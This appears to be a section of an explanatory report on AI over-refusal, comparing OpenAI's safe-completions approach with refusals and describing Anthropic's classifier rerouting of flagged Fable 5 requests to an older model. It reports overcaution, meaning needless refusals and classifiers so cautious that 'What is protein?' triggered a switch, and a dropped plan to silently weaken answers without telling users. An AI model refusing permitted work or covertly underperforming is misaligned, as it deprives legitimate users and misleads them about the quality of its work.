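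Much of the gain on malicious requests probably came from better refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3. Better refusals are worth having, but they don't mean that the model wrongly refused fewer people. The smaller gains on harmless and unclear requests are more relevant to needless refusal.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time, the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time, and the two equally helpful the rest of the time. A comparison of GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

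Biology is a hard case because many legitimate questions could also help someone make a weapon. Refusing them all would be simple but would block students and researchers. In a controlled comparison on 620 biology prompts, some of them harmless, the version with safe completions was as safe as the other version and about half a point more helpful.

In response to the firework question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template for the user to fill in. For a licensed technician, this is better than a refusal but less than they asked for. A test that counts only refusals might record it as a complete success. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims for a middle course. It keeps the model's decision about what to refuse, but steers the refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

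### Passing a request to a weaker model

A developer can also have a less capable model answer the risky requests. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Separate programs called classifiers check each request, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers if they detect a subject on Anthropic's list: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also describes the automatic rerouting.

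The reasoning is that Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and can give an attacker less help than Fable 5 could. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which is closer to a wheelchair slowing down than stopping.

Because false alarms do less damage, a developer can tolerate more of them, and Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered the switch. At launch, the switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both justified and needless switches, and the rate varies widely between users. Someone planning a holiday may never notice the classifiers, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises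 against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development.

The low refusal rates in Anthropic's system card don't include these switches, because Anthropic ran those tests without the classifiers. A biologist could therefore find Fable 5.1 frequently unavailable, even though it refused none of the harmless requests in tests without added instructions. Anthropic expects fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, but more than with Opus 5. The arrangement continued with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5, with Opus 4.8 still as the fallback.

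Users can respond to a switch only if they know about it. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. A researcher could have mistaken a weakened answer for the model's best work and would have had no reason to try another model. Understanding AI reports that, after protests, Anthropic replaced this plan the next evening with a switch to Opus 4.8 that was disclosed to users.

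Claude's apps now notify the user of each switch and show which model answered. If the user turns automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit it or pick another model. The weaker fallback model may block the request too. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them. Switching is off by default for developers who build their own software on Fable, and until they set it up, a blocked request ends without an answer.
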